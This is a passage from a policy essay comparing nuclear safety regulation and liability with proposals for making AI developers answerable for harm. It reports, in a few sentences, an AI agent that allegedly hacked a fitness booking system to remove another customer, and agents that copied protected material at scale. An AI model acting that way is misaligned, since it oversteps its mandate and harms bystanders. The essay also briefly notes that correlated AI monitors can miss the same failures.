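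Requiring AI agents to obey the law would also leave much harm unaddressed. The recommendation model in Korinek and Balwit's example increased political polarisation by maximising engagement, which is generally legal, so a law-following version would do the same. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe legal compliance as a lower bound on acceptable behaviour, to be combined with ethical training and with regulation of AI companies.

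## How nuclear law sets safety targets, licences and liability

A regulator who tests AI agents before deployment has to decide how often an agent may fail. US nuclear regulators have faced the same question about reactors since the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the phrase. Congress left the definition to the Atomic Energy Commission and later its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

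For two decades the regulators could not calculate the chance of a serious accident. They made pessimistic assumptions about a set of possible accidents and required several layers of protection against them, an approach called *defence in depth*. A method for estimating the risk of a whole plant first became available in 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety objectives better. The NRC began testing draft goals in 1983 and adopted the final version in August 1986.

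### From everyday accidents to a reactor target

The 1986 policy states its goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any member of the public, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of other ways of generating electricity. The NRC then put a number on "significant". For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. The NRC uses the same percentage for cancer deaths among people within ten miles.

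White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, sets out the arithmetic. The NRC assumes that accidents of all kinds kill five in every 10,000 Americans a year, a figure from the 1970s, when about half of those deaths happened on the roads. The permitted risk from a reactor is therefore

0.001 × 5 × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-7 a year,

or one in two million. If 2,000 people live within a mile of a plant, that allows an average of one prompt death every 1,000 years. For cancer, the NRC assumes a background risk of two in 1,000 a year, so the limit is 2 × 10^-6, or one in 500,000.

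A target tied to other risks moves when those risks change. The accidental death rate rose to 6.8 in 10,000 by 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC updated its figure automatically, it could allow reactors to become more dangerous because more people were dying of overdoses. White doubts that overdoses belong in the total, since the policy refers to accidents to which Americans are "generally exposed".

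Checking a plant against the health targets requires modelling where radiation would travel and how many people it would harm, so the NRC routinely uses two simpler targets. The chance of severe damage to the reactor core should be below one in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a *large early release*, a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can leave, below one in 100,000 a year. A plant that barely meets the second target still meets the health target if such a release has less than a 5 per cent chance of killing an average neighbour, because the annual health target of 5 × 10^-7 divided by 10^-5 is 0.05.

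The NRC took years to find intermediate targets that worked. Its 1986 policy proposed limiting the chance of a "large release" to one in a million per year, but didn't define the term. In 1993 the staff reported that under any definition this limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health targets it was supposed to represent, and the NRC gave up trying to define a large release.

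The goals also leave out some serious harms. They cover deaths but not contaminated land, and the NRC chose not to add a goal for land even after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The 1983 version excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the NRC had no basis for measuring those risks.

### A small fault tree

The 94 reactors operating in the United States need about 106 years to accumulate 10,000 reactor-years, so experience alone cannot show whether they meet the core damage target. Analysts therefore use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates the risk of core damage from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to count. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to fail for the core to be damaged, and look up how often similar pumps, valves and generators have failed.

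Here is a simplified example with invented figures. A plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start on 2 per cent of attempts. A *fault tree* is a diagram that joins such failures with "and" or "or". The plant loses emergency power if the first generator *and* the second fail, so the analyst multiplies their chances of failure: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But contaminated fuel could stop both generators at once, which she gives a chance of 0.001. The plant loses emergency power if the separate failures *or* the shared one occurs, so she adds the two figures and gets 0.0014.

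The plant also has a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without the generators, and it fails one time in ten. The chance of core damage from this sequence is

0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 7 × 10^-6 a year.

This uses up 7 per cent of the core damage target. The analyst would then add the results for burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and every other sequence she can think of. If she had forgotten about the fuel, she would have reported two in a million instead of seven, so most of the calculated risk comes from one way that two supposedly independent machines can fail together.

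A complete assessment has three levels. The first estimates the chance of core damage, the second how much radioactive material would escape, and the third what it would do to people and land. Each level adds uncertainty. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a longstanding critic of the industry's safety record, compares the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same design and owner. The original assessments estimated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two.

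### How the target reaches a plant

The NRC decided in 1990 that such estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. A company needs a licence, which is a restriction, to build and run a reactor, and it must follow detailed rules on siting, design, construction and operation. The NRC presumes that a plant gives adequate protection if it complies with these rules, and uses the safety goals to help judge whether the rules are strict enough. The safety goals limit the chance of harm and don't address a reactor's purpose, so they are not goal rules in the sense used for AI.

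The goals also limit how much the NRC can demand from existing plants. It can order whatever adequate protection requires. Beyond that, it can require a change only if the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. A modification that cuts the annual chance of core damage by one in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial. If a plant's annual chance is already only two in 100,000, no modification can cut it by that much, so the NRC needs other reasons to require one.

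When the staff drafted a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, they tried to make the health targets a legal requirement, but the commissioners refused. White explains that the revised proposal lets each applicant choose and defend its own measure of overall risk, and he warns against using any such measure as the only test of safety.

The NRC enforces its rules through inspections and the power to shut plants down. Its inspectors work full-time at the plants, and it can fine an owner, order changes, or suspend or revoke a licence. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

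The NRC was less firm with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the agency let the owner run it until February 2002. The next month, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw an AI model that thousands of businesses depend on would face similar pressure.

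### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who compensates the public. It caps the industry's liability, which helped persuade private companies to invest in nuclear power. The figures below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and date from July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
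| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Further relief | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Reactor owners pay the remaining $9.5 billion, split equally among the 95 reactors, or $100 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors pays $1 billion, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this shared layer a form of industry self-insurance. Owners pay into it only after an accident, and the American Nuclear Society notes that they can do so in annual instalments.

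The three layers together provide a little over $16 billion. If that isn't enough, Congress has committed to considering further relief but has not promised a particular sum. The current law runs until the end of 2065.

The system has had one serious test in the United States, the Three Mile Island accident. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action by local residents over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the total cost was about $71 million. Private insurance at the time provided $140 million, so the other reactor owners paid nothing. The accident showed that insurers can pay small claims quickly, but the shared layer of coverage, which reactor owners fund, has never had to cover a disaster.

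Critics call the cap a subsidy because victims or taxpayers bear any damage above it. The subsidy's value depends on the chance of an extreme accident. If an accident costing $200 billion happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the pool leaves about $184 billion unpaid, and the subsidy is worth $1.84 million per reactor per year. If it happens once in a million reactor-years, the subsidy is worth $184,000. For comparison, the average owner of a single-reactor site paid about $1.1 million in 2025 for the first $500 million of cover. Nobody can observe the probability of such an accident, so opponents and defenders of the cap can reach estimates of the subsidy that differ tenfold just by assuming different probabilities.

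Defenders reply that the pool gives every owner a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect members' plants and compare their performance. The Act's mutual liability is one plausible reason for this cooperation, but the companies also knew that another meltdown could turn the public against all of them.

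The pool also does little to reward a careful operator. In the $10 billion example, the company that caused the accident pays the same $100 million into the pool as each innocent reactor owner. But it also loses its reactor and has to clean up the site, for which the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance. These losses probably do more to make an operator careful than its payment into the pool does.

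An AI pool would have far fewer members. Five developers contributing $158 million each would raise $790 million. Each would have to commit $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, which the largest could probably afford. But AI developers compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret, so they would be less willing than electricity companies to let one another's inspectors in.

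### What licensing costs

The US government authorised 133 civilian reactors for construction between 1954 and 1978. Only two new ones have entered commercial operation since, according to an executive order quoted in POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The order blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for slow reviews and hourly fees, which it suggests rewarded delay.

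The figures do not prove this, because orders would probably have fallen under any regulator. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1970s, interest rates rose, and gas-fired plants later became cheap competitors. The evidence about changing rules is stronger. White cites a 1979 Congressional Budget Office study that found much of the delay came from regulators changing requirements during construction, which forced owners to redesign their reactors. If a company has spent $5 billion on an unfinished plant at 7 per cent interest, each year of delay costs it $350 million.

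White describes two styles of licensing that correspond roughly to Kaplow's standards and rules. In "licensing by order", officials judge each application separately against broad requirements, so reviews are slow and hard to predict. In "licensing by rule", they check applications against published criteria, which is faster unless an applicant proposes a design the criteria don't cover. An AI licensing agency would have to begin with licensing by order, since nobody has written adequate criteria yet.

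The NRC requested $971.5 million for fiscal 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* (2026). The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) recommends that taxpayers cover more of the agency's costs so that it can reduce or abolish application fees. It also proposes ending the hearings that the law requires even when nobody objects to a licence. It prefers such narrow changes to an overhaul.

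### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

The United States chose to overhaul its nuclear licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut licensing fees for advanced reactors. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 then gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to rewrite its regulations, and set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on the continued operation of old ones. In March 2026 the NRC completed its new framework for advanced reactors, which lets designers show that they achieve a safety outcome instead of following rules written for conventional plants (Broadband Breakfast, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework*, 2026).

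Contested hearings used to take years. An NRC rule published on 3 November 2026 limits them to 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the application's complexity, and starts them before the staff finish their technical review (The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026)). The rule applies to cases announced from 3 December, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Another new rule lets applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors.

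Even the faster system would be slow for AI. Developers often replace their leading models within a year, so a model could be obsolete before its 18-month review ended.

The proposal most instructive for AI concerns radiation. The NRC sets maximum doses, but for 50 years it has also required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 it proposed dropping this second requirement. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the change in a Federal News Network interview, *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026). He compared the requirement to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit that they must also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Drivers, police officers and courts, he argued, would all interpret that rule differently.

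His point about clarity is fair, but a dose limit alone gives operators no legal reason to go below it, just as a speed limit gives drivers no legal reason to go slower. That matters because the NRC has kept the scientific model in which cancer risk rises with every increase in dose, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports. Under that model, even a dose just below the limit does avoidable harm. The agency proposes requiring stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the limit. It also expects operators to keep doses low because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses in some cases, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

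The NRC is losing experts while it speeds up licensing. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most experienced staff were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its independent safety advisory committee, which drafted the first numerical safety goals in 1980 (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026)). It is too early to say whether the reforms have made reactors cheaper or less safe.

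### Numerical risk limits for AI

Some researchers want similar limits for frontier models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the British nuclear industry, where a plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A legislature could set comparable limits for AI before any company has a finished model to defend.

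The US nuclear target suggests how strict an AI limit might be. Suppose a model could cause a catastrophe that kills 1 per cent of the population. To keep each person's risk below 5 × 10^-7 a year, the annual chance of that catastrophe would have to be below 5 × 10^-7 ÷ 0.01, or one in 20,000. That limit may be too lenient, because the final nuclear health targets give no extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, although the NRC's advisers had wanted them to.

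Nobody can yet show that a frontier model meets such a limit. Nuclear analysts know the main ways a core can overheat and have decades of records on pumps and generators. AI analysts have no comparable list of failures, and a language model has no separate parts whose failure rates they could look up. Developers also replace models so often that data on one may be of little use in assessing the next. Much of the danger comes from deliberate misuse, which resembles the sabotage that the NRC left out of its 1983 goals.

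Shared failures are also hard to rule out in AI systems. A developer might use two copies of a model to check a third for dangerous behaviour, and each copy might miss 1 per cent of cases in tests. If the copies failed independently, both would miss one case in 10,000. But they have the same training and so probably miss the same cases, just as two generators running on the same bad fuel would probably both fail. The share of cases that both miss could therefore be close to 1 per cent.

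*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI companies usually express acceptable risk through capability thresholds rather than probabilities, like the tiers that signatories of the EU's Code set for themselves. Like the NRC's core damage target, these thresholds stand in for something harder to calculate. But the NRC can check its target against a public limit on deaths, while AI companies have no agreed limit to check theirs against. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this gap has allowed AI's promoters to replace accepted risk tolerances with the logic of an arms race and so lower safety standards.

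Many developers also measure *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to a baseline, which varies between developers. The NRC compares the risk from reactors with the risk from car crashes and other accidents outside the nuclear industry. Some of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored instead compare a model with its competitors, so the baseline rises with every release. If five successive models each added 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, the total risk would rise by 61 per cent.

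Researchers have started to quantify AI risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites work by Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted the nuclear method of risk assessment to AI by tracing paths from a model's abilities to harm. In a 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate probabilities from the results of a hacking benchmark.

A simple estimate of this kind might assume that there are 200 criminal groups and that 10 per cent of them try a certain attack each year. If a model raises their success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, and a successful attack costs $50 million, the model adds 20 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $10 million, of expected damage a year. The calculation is as easy as the one for the generators, but all four inputs (the number of groups, the share that try, the added success rate and the cost) are judgements. If each could be three times too high or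 too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about $120,000 to $810 million.

Such estimates are still useful for identifying which input matters most and where a safeguard would help. But they are too uncertain to decide whether a company may release a model. The NRC reached the same conclusion in 1990 about reactor estimates based on much better data. Even without good numbers, the government had regulated reactors using pessimistic assumptions and layers of protection, and it had authorised all 133 of the early ones before it had a safety goal. An AI regulator could do the same while it collects the failure records needed to set a numerical limit later. The EU's duty to report serious incidents is a start, but nuclear analysts also rely on records of the many minor faults that never caused an accident.

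## Making developers pay for the harm their systems cause

A legislature can also make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which doesn't require setting a numerical limit on risk. *Tort* law, the law on compensating injuries, already gives AI developers an incentive to prevent harm, because people can sue them without a new statute. How well this works depends on what the victim must prove and whether the developer can pay.

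### What the victim has to prove

Under *negligence*, a developer pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. A former US consumer-protection official told a congressional panel that a victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a recognised injury (Keith, 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*). To decide what is reasonable, American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it prevents, as Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 to 2 per cent. It would prevent $3 million of expected harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent under this test.

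Under *product liability*, the victim has to show that the product's design was defective, that the particular copy was badly made, or that it lacked a proper warning. In many US states, a victim who challenges the design must also describe a reasonable alternative, such as a chatbot that refers suicidal users to a crisis line. Although American lawyers call this liability strict, the test for design and warnings is close to a test of whether the company was careful.

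Under true *strict liability*, the victim has to prove only that the activity caused the harm. Courts apply this rule to activities that are uncommon and dangerous even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

| Rule | What the victim must prove | What a careful developer pays |
|---|---|---|
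| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the harm | Nothing |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Nothing, unless the product was defective anyway |
| Strict liability | That the activity caused the harm | The full harm |

In the example, a developer that installs the safeguard still leaves $2 million of expected harm. Other people bear that harm under negligence, but strict liability makes the developer pay for it, which gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to demand, or to release the model to fewer people. This incentive matters for AI because outsiders know little about what a developer could have done, and the industry has few settled practices to compare the developer's conduct with.

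Weil thinks developing frontier AI should count as abnormally dangerous. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts courts will agree if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). He still expects negligence law to do some good, as it has in computer security. Lawmakers have gone further before, imposing strict liability on early aviation, as the law professor Bryan Choi notes in DT Next's newspaper editorial *Product liability*. A legislature could do the same for frontier models without waiting for the courts to accept it.

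### Tracing harm to a model

All three rules require proof of causation. Axios describes an Australian case in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The customer lost very little, but it is hard to say whom she could sue. The man asked only for a place in the class. One company may have built the agent on a second company's model and run it on a third company's computers, and each can blame the others.

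*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses a harder case, in which a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends and the system creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can answer that it sells a tool with many legitimate uses.

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The way it pursued its goal would be a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of who influenced what and divide the blame. For the copied material, it might ask whether the system could recognise a copyright notice and whether the developer had trained it to stop at one.

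Making developers pay for harm takes good records. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School warns in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that one agent may divide a task among thousands of others, after which no human can easily reconstruct the decisions. But victims do not always need to reconstruct them. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, as the law professor Anat Lior told Axios. A court could draw the same inference about an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. Such an inference would help much less after a suicide, where illness, family trouble and months of conversation with a chatbot may all have contributed.

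Developers also have less incentive to prevent harm when causation is hard to prove. If victims can prove it in only one case in four, a strictly liable developer expects to pay for a quarter of the harm it does. The $2 million safeguard would then save it only $750,000 in liability, so it would leave the safeguard out. The developer usually holds the logs, so the cheapest remedy is probably for courts to make it produce them and to presume causation if it refuses.

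### A harm larger than the developer's assets

Even perfect proof would not be enough for the largest harms. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and its model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A $200 million precaution would halve the risk.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $100 million |
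| Expected loss with the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |

The precaution would give society a net gain of $300 million. But the developer would spend $200 million on it and save only $50 million, because any damage beyond $100 billion costs the developer nothing. It therefore skips the precaution, even if it is strictly liable and certain to lose in court. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*.

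A negligence rule does slightly better. A developer that takes the precaution is not careless and owes nothing, so it saves the whole $100 million of expected liability instead of half. That is still too little to justify the precaution, which would pay for itself only if the developer had assets of more than $200 billion under negligence, or more than $400 billion under strict liability. A company can also make the problem worse by moving the project into a subsidiary. If the subsidiary had $1 billion of assets and the courts respected the separation, the saving under strict liability would fall to $500,000.

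Requiring developers to carry insurance makes more money available to compensate victims. In this example, though, the law would have to require $300 billion of cover before a strictly liable developer broke even on the precaution. The whole compensation system under the Price-Anderson Act, built up over decades, provides about $16 billion.

### Charging for the catastrophe in a smaller case

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could collect compensation. He proposes making the developer pay for that risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller accident that shows the system could have caused a far worse one. The court would add *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation. American courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but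 Weil would award them to reflect the uninsurable risk.

In the example above, the developer's assets would not cover $900 billion of the damage, so $900 million of the expected harm goes unpaid. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage. To collect the missing $900 million through that accident, the court would have to set punitive damages at

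$900 million ÷ 0.05 = $18 billion.

The developer now expects to pay $900 million in punitive damages and $100 million for the catastrophe, which together equal the full expected harm. If the $200 million precaution halves both risks, it cuts the developer's expected payments by about $500 million, so the developer will take it.

The method works only if a smaller accident is reasonably likely to happen before the catastrophe. If the chance of that accident were 0.5 per cent, the award would have to be $180 billion, which this developer could not pay. If a weakness caused no smaller accident first, no court would hear a case about it before the catastrophe.

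Weil therefore combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and the required cover would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer that might owe $18 billion has good reason to inspect the developer before covering it. If every insurer refused, the developer could not release the model, so the insurance requirement would act as a licence granted by private companies. Some states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurers pay punitive damages, because the wrongdoer is supposed to bear the loss, so lawmakers would have to make an exception.

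Scholars disagree about how much weight to put on liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem of externalities. Weil's reply is strongest for harms that developers can afford to pay for. For the largest harms, it depends on whether courts could calculate and collect the punitive damages.

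### Objections to Weil's proposal

A developer might prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a $30 million filter cuts the chance of a small accident from 5 to 1 per cent but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. The filter saves the developer $720 million in expected punitive damages, while the victims of small accidents gain only $800,000. Society also loses the warning that a small accident would have given. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that liability could have this effect. He would make the award depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm and the uninsurable risk rise and fall together. An accident that a simple filter could have prevented would then add little to the punitive damages. This correction is right in principle, but courts would have another technical quantity to estimate.

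The court already has to estimate two probabilities that nobody can measure. The $18 billion award is based on a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. It would be $1.8 billion if jurors put the chance at 0.01 per cent, and $180 billion if they put it at 1 per cent. Two juries could hear the same evidence and reasonably differ this much. The Institute for Law & AI warned US senators that courts, which are confined to the facts of individual cases, may respond slowly to AI, and that uncertain liability may penalise the wrong people.

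Constitutional law is a further barrier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. A punitive award of $18 billion on top of $20 million in compensation would be 900 times as large. The Court has allowed juries to consider harm that might have happened, which helps Weil, but he would be asking for far more than it has usually accepted.

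Developers might also become too cautious. A model might bring $5 billion of benefits to medical research but earn its developer only $500 million. If the developer had to pay for $1 billion of expected harm, it would withhold the model, and society would lose a net $4 billion. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) claims more broadly that a product-liability bill in the Senate would set back American AI and the economy.

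Medical implants offer some evidence for this worry. After lawsuits over jaw implants bankrupted their manufacturer around 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of cheap material used in each implant. Several large chemical companies then stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of implants fell compared with other medical devices. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of small firms might likewise cut off those in medicine or finance, where a single mistake is expensive.

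### Insurers' first response to AI

A duty to insure works only if insurers will sell the cover. Since January 2026, the organisation that writes standard policy forms for many American insurers has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought regulators' permission for their own exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its version.

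An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not one developer's mistake that produced thousands of losses at once. An insurer normally protects itself by covering many customers whose accidents are unrelated, but this does not work if all the customers use the same model.

Some insurers are selling cover for AI instead. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy for businesses whose customers sue them over a faulty AI tool. This is useful for a shop with a bad chatbot, but the frontier developers had far less cover than their worst accidents would require. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is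 0.03 per cent of the $1 trillion harm in the example.

New rights to sue may make insurers more reluctant to cover AI developers. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* mentions a Michigan bill that would let minors and their guardians bring claims over companion chatbots. If insurers respond by adding more exclusions, a law requiring insurance could effectively ban any developer that nobody will cover. A government would need a shared insurance pool or public backing to avoid this, and the panel Keith describes discussed a pool modeled on nuclear insurance.

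### Evidence from other industries

The editorial in DT Next credits lawsuits with forcing the makers of cars, aeroplanes and tobacco to change their products or restrict access to them. That is plausible, but regulation and public opinion changed at the same time, so studies of a single change in the law are more informative.

Small oil and gas producers in Texas are the closest parallel to the judgment-proof developer. They could avoid paying for damage by going bankrupt, until the state required them to post a bond. According to Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), about 6 per cent of producers then left the market immediately, mainly small firms with poor environmental records, and well blowouts and water contamination fell sharply across the industry.

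Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaking underground fuel tanks in Michigan. The state ended a public fund that paid for clean-ups, so owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. Both studies suggest that it matters a great deal whether someone with money backs the promise to pay.

Other results are less favorable to liability. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that accidents then became less likely, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect to recover damages from the manufacturer. If developers paid for every misuse of an AI agent, the people instructing it might likewise take less care.

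Studies of medicine disagree about whether liability makes patients safer. Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared patients in the US military system who could sue their doctors with patients who could not. Hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on those who could not, with no measurable harm to their health, which suggests that some doctors order unnecessary treatment to protect themselves. But Zabinski and Black (2022) found that hospital safety gradually worsened in five states after they capped malpractice damages.

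All these accidents happen often enough for researchers to count them, and their causes are fairly well understood. The studies support using liability and insurance against everyday AI harms, but they give no direct evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The European directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what its system did. Victims would still have had to prove the fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Negligence claims over AI therefore remain under each country's law.

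The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces its earlier law, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Suppose a home-energy assistant overheats a boiler and burns down a family's house. The family cannot inspect the model, but if it presents a plausible claim, it can ask the court to order the company to disclose its records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even with the records, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

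Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. A company whose servers an agent has hacked cannot claim, and neither can a customer who loses only money because of bad investment advice. A developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. AI developers could use this defence widely, because researchers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. The directive also does not require developers to carry insurance, so it does not ensure that victims are compensated when a developer cannot afford to pay.

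### American chatbot cases

The best-known American case began after a 14-year-old Florida boy, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the companion app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She held that the app could count as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* highlights this distinction, which allowed a complaint about missing age checks to go ahead. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment.

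At this point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. The court therefore never decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide those questions. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

Later cases may settle more. Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI in August 2026, including claims that ChatGPT contributed to deaths and mental distress. According to DT Next, the widow of a man shot dead at Florida State University accuses the company of letting ChatGPT help the suspect plan the attack. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) discusses *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, in which a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexual images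 at users' request. She has sued only the developer. In both cases users allegedly chose to do wrong with the product's help, so the developers will probably argue that the users caused the harm.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. A developer could be liable for a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or, under strict liability, a defective product, even one made with all possible care. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that plaintiffs could use circumstantial evidence to show a defect, much as Lior suggests for the driverless car.

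The bill would also make it harder to avoid liability by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The AI LEAD Act would strike out terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Companies that deploy AI would be liable if they substantially altered a system without permission or deliberately misused it. Otherwise they could usually leave the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that states could keep stronger protections that fit the Act's principles. The table of contents in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* lists no section on insurance.

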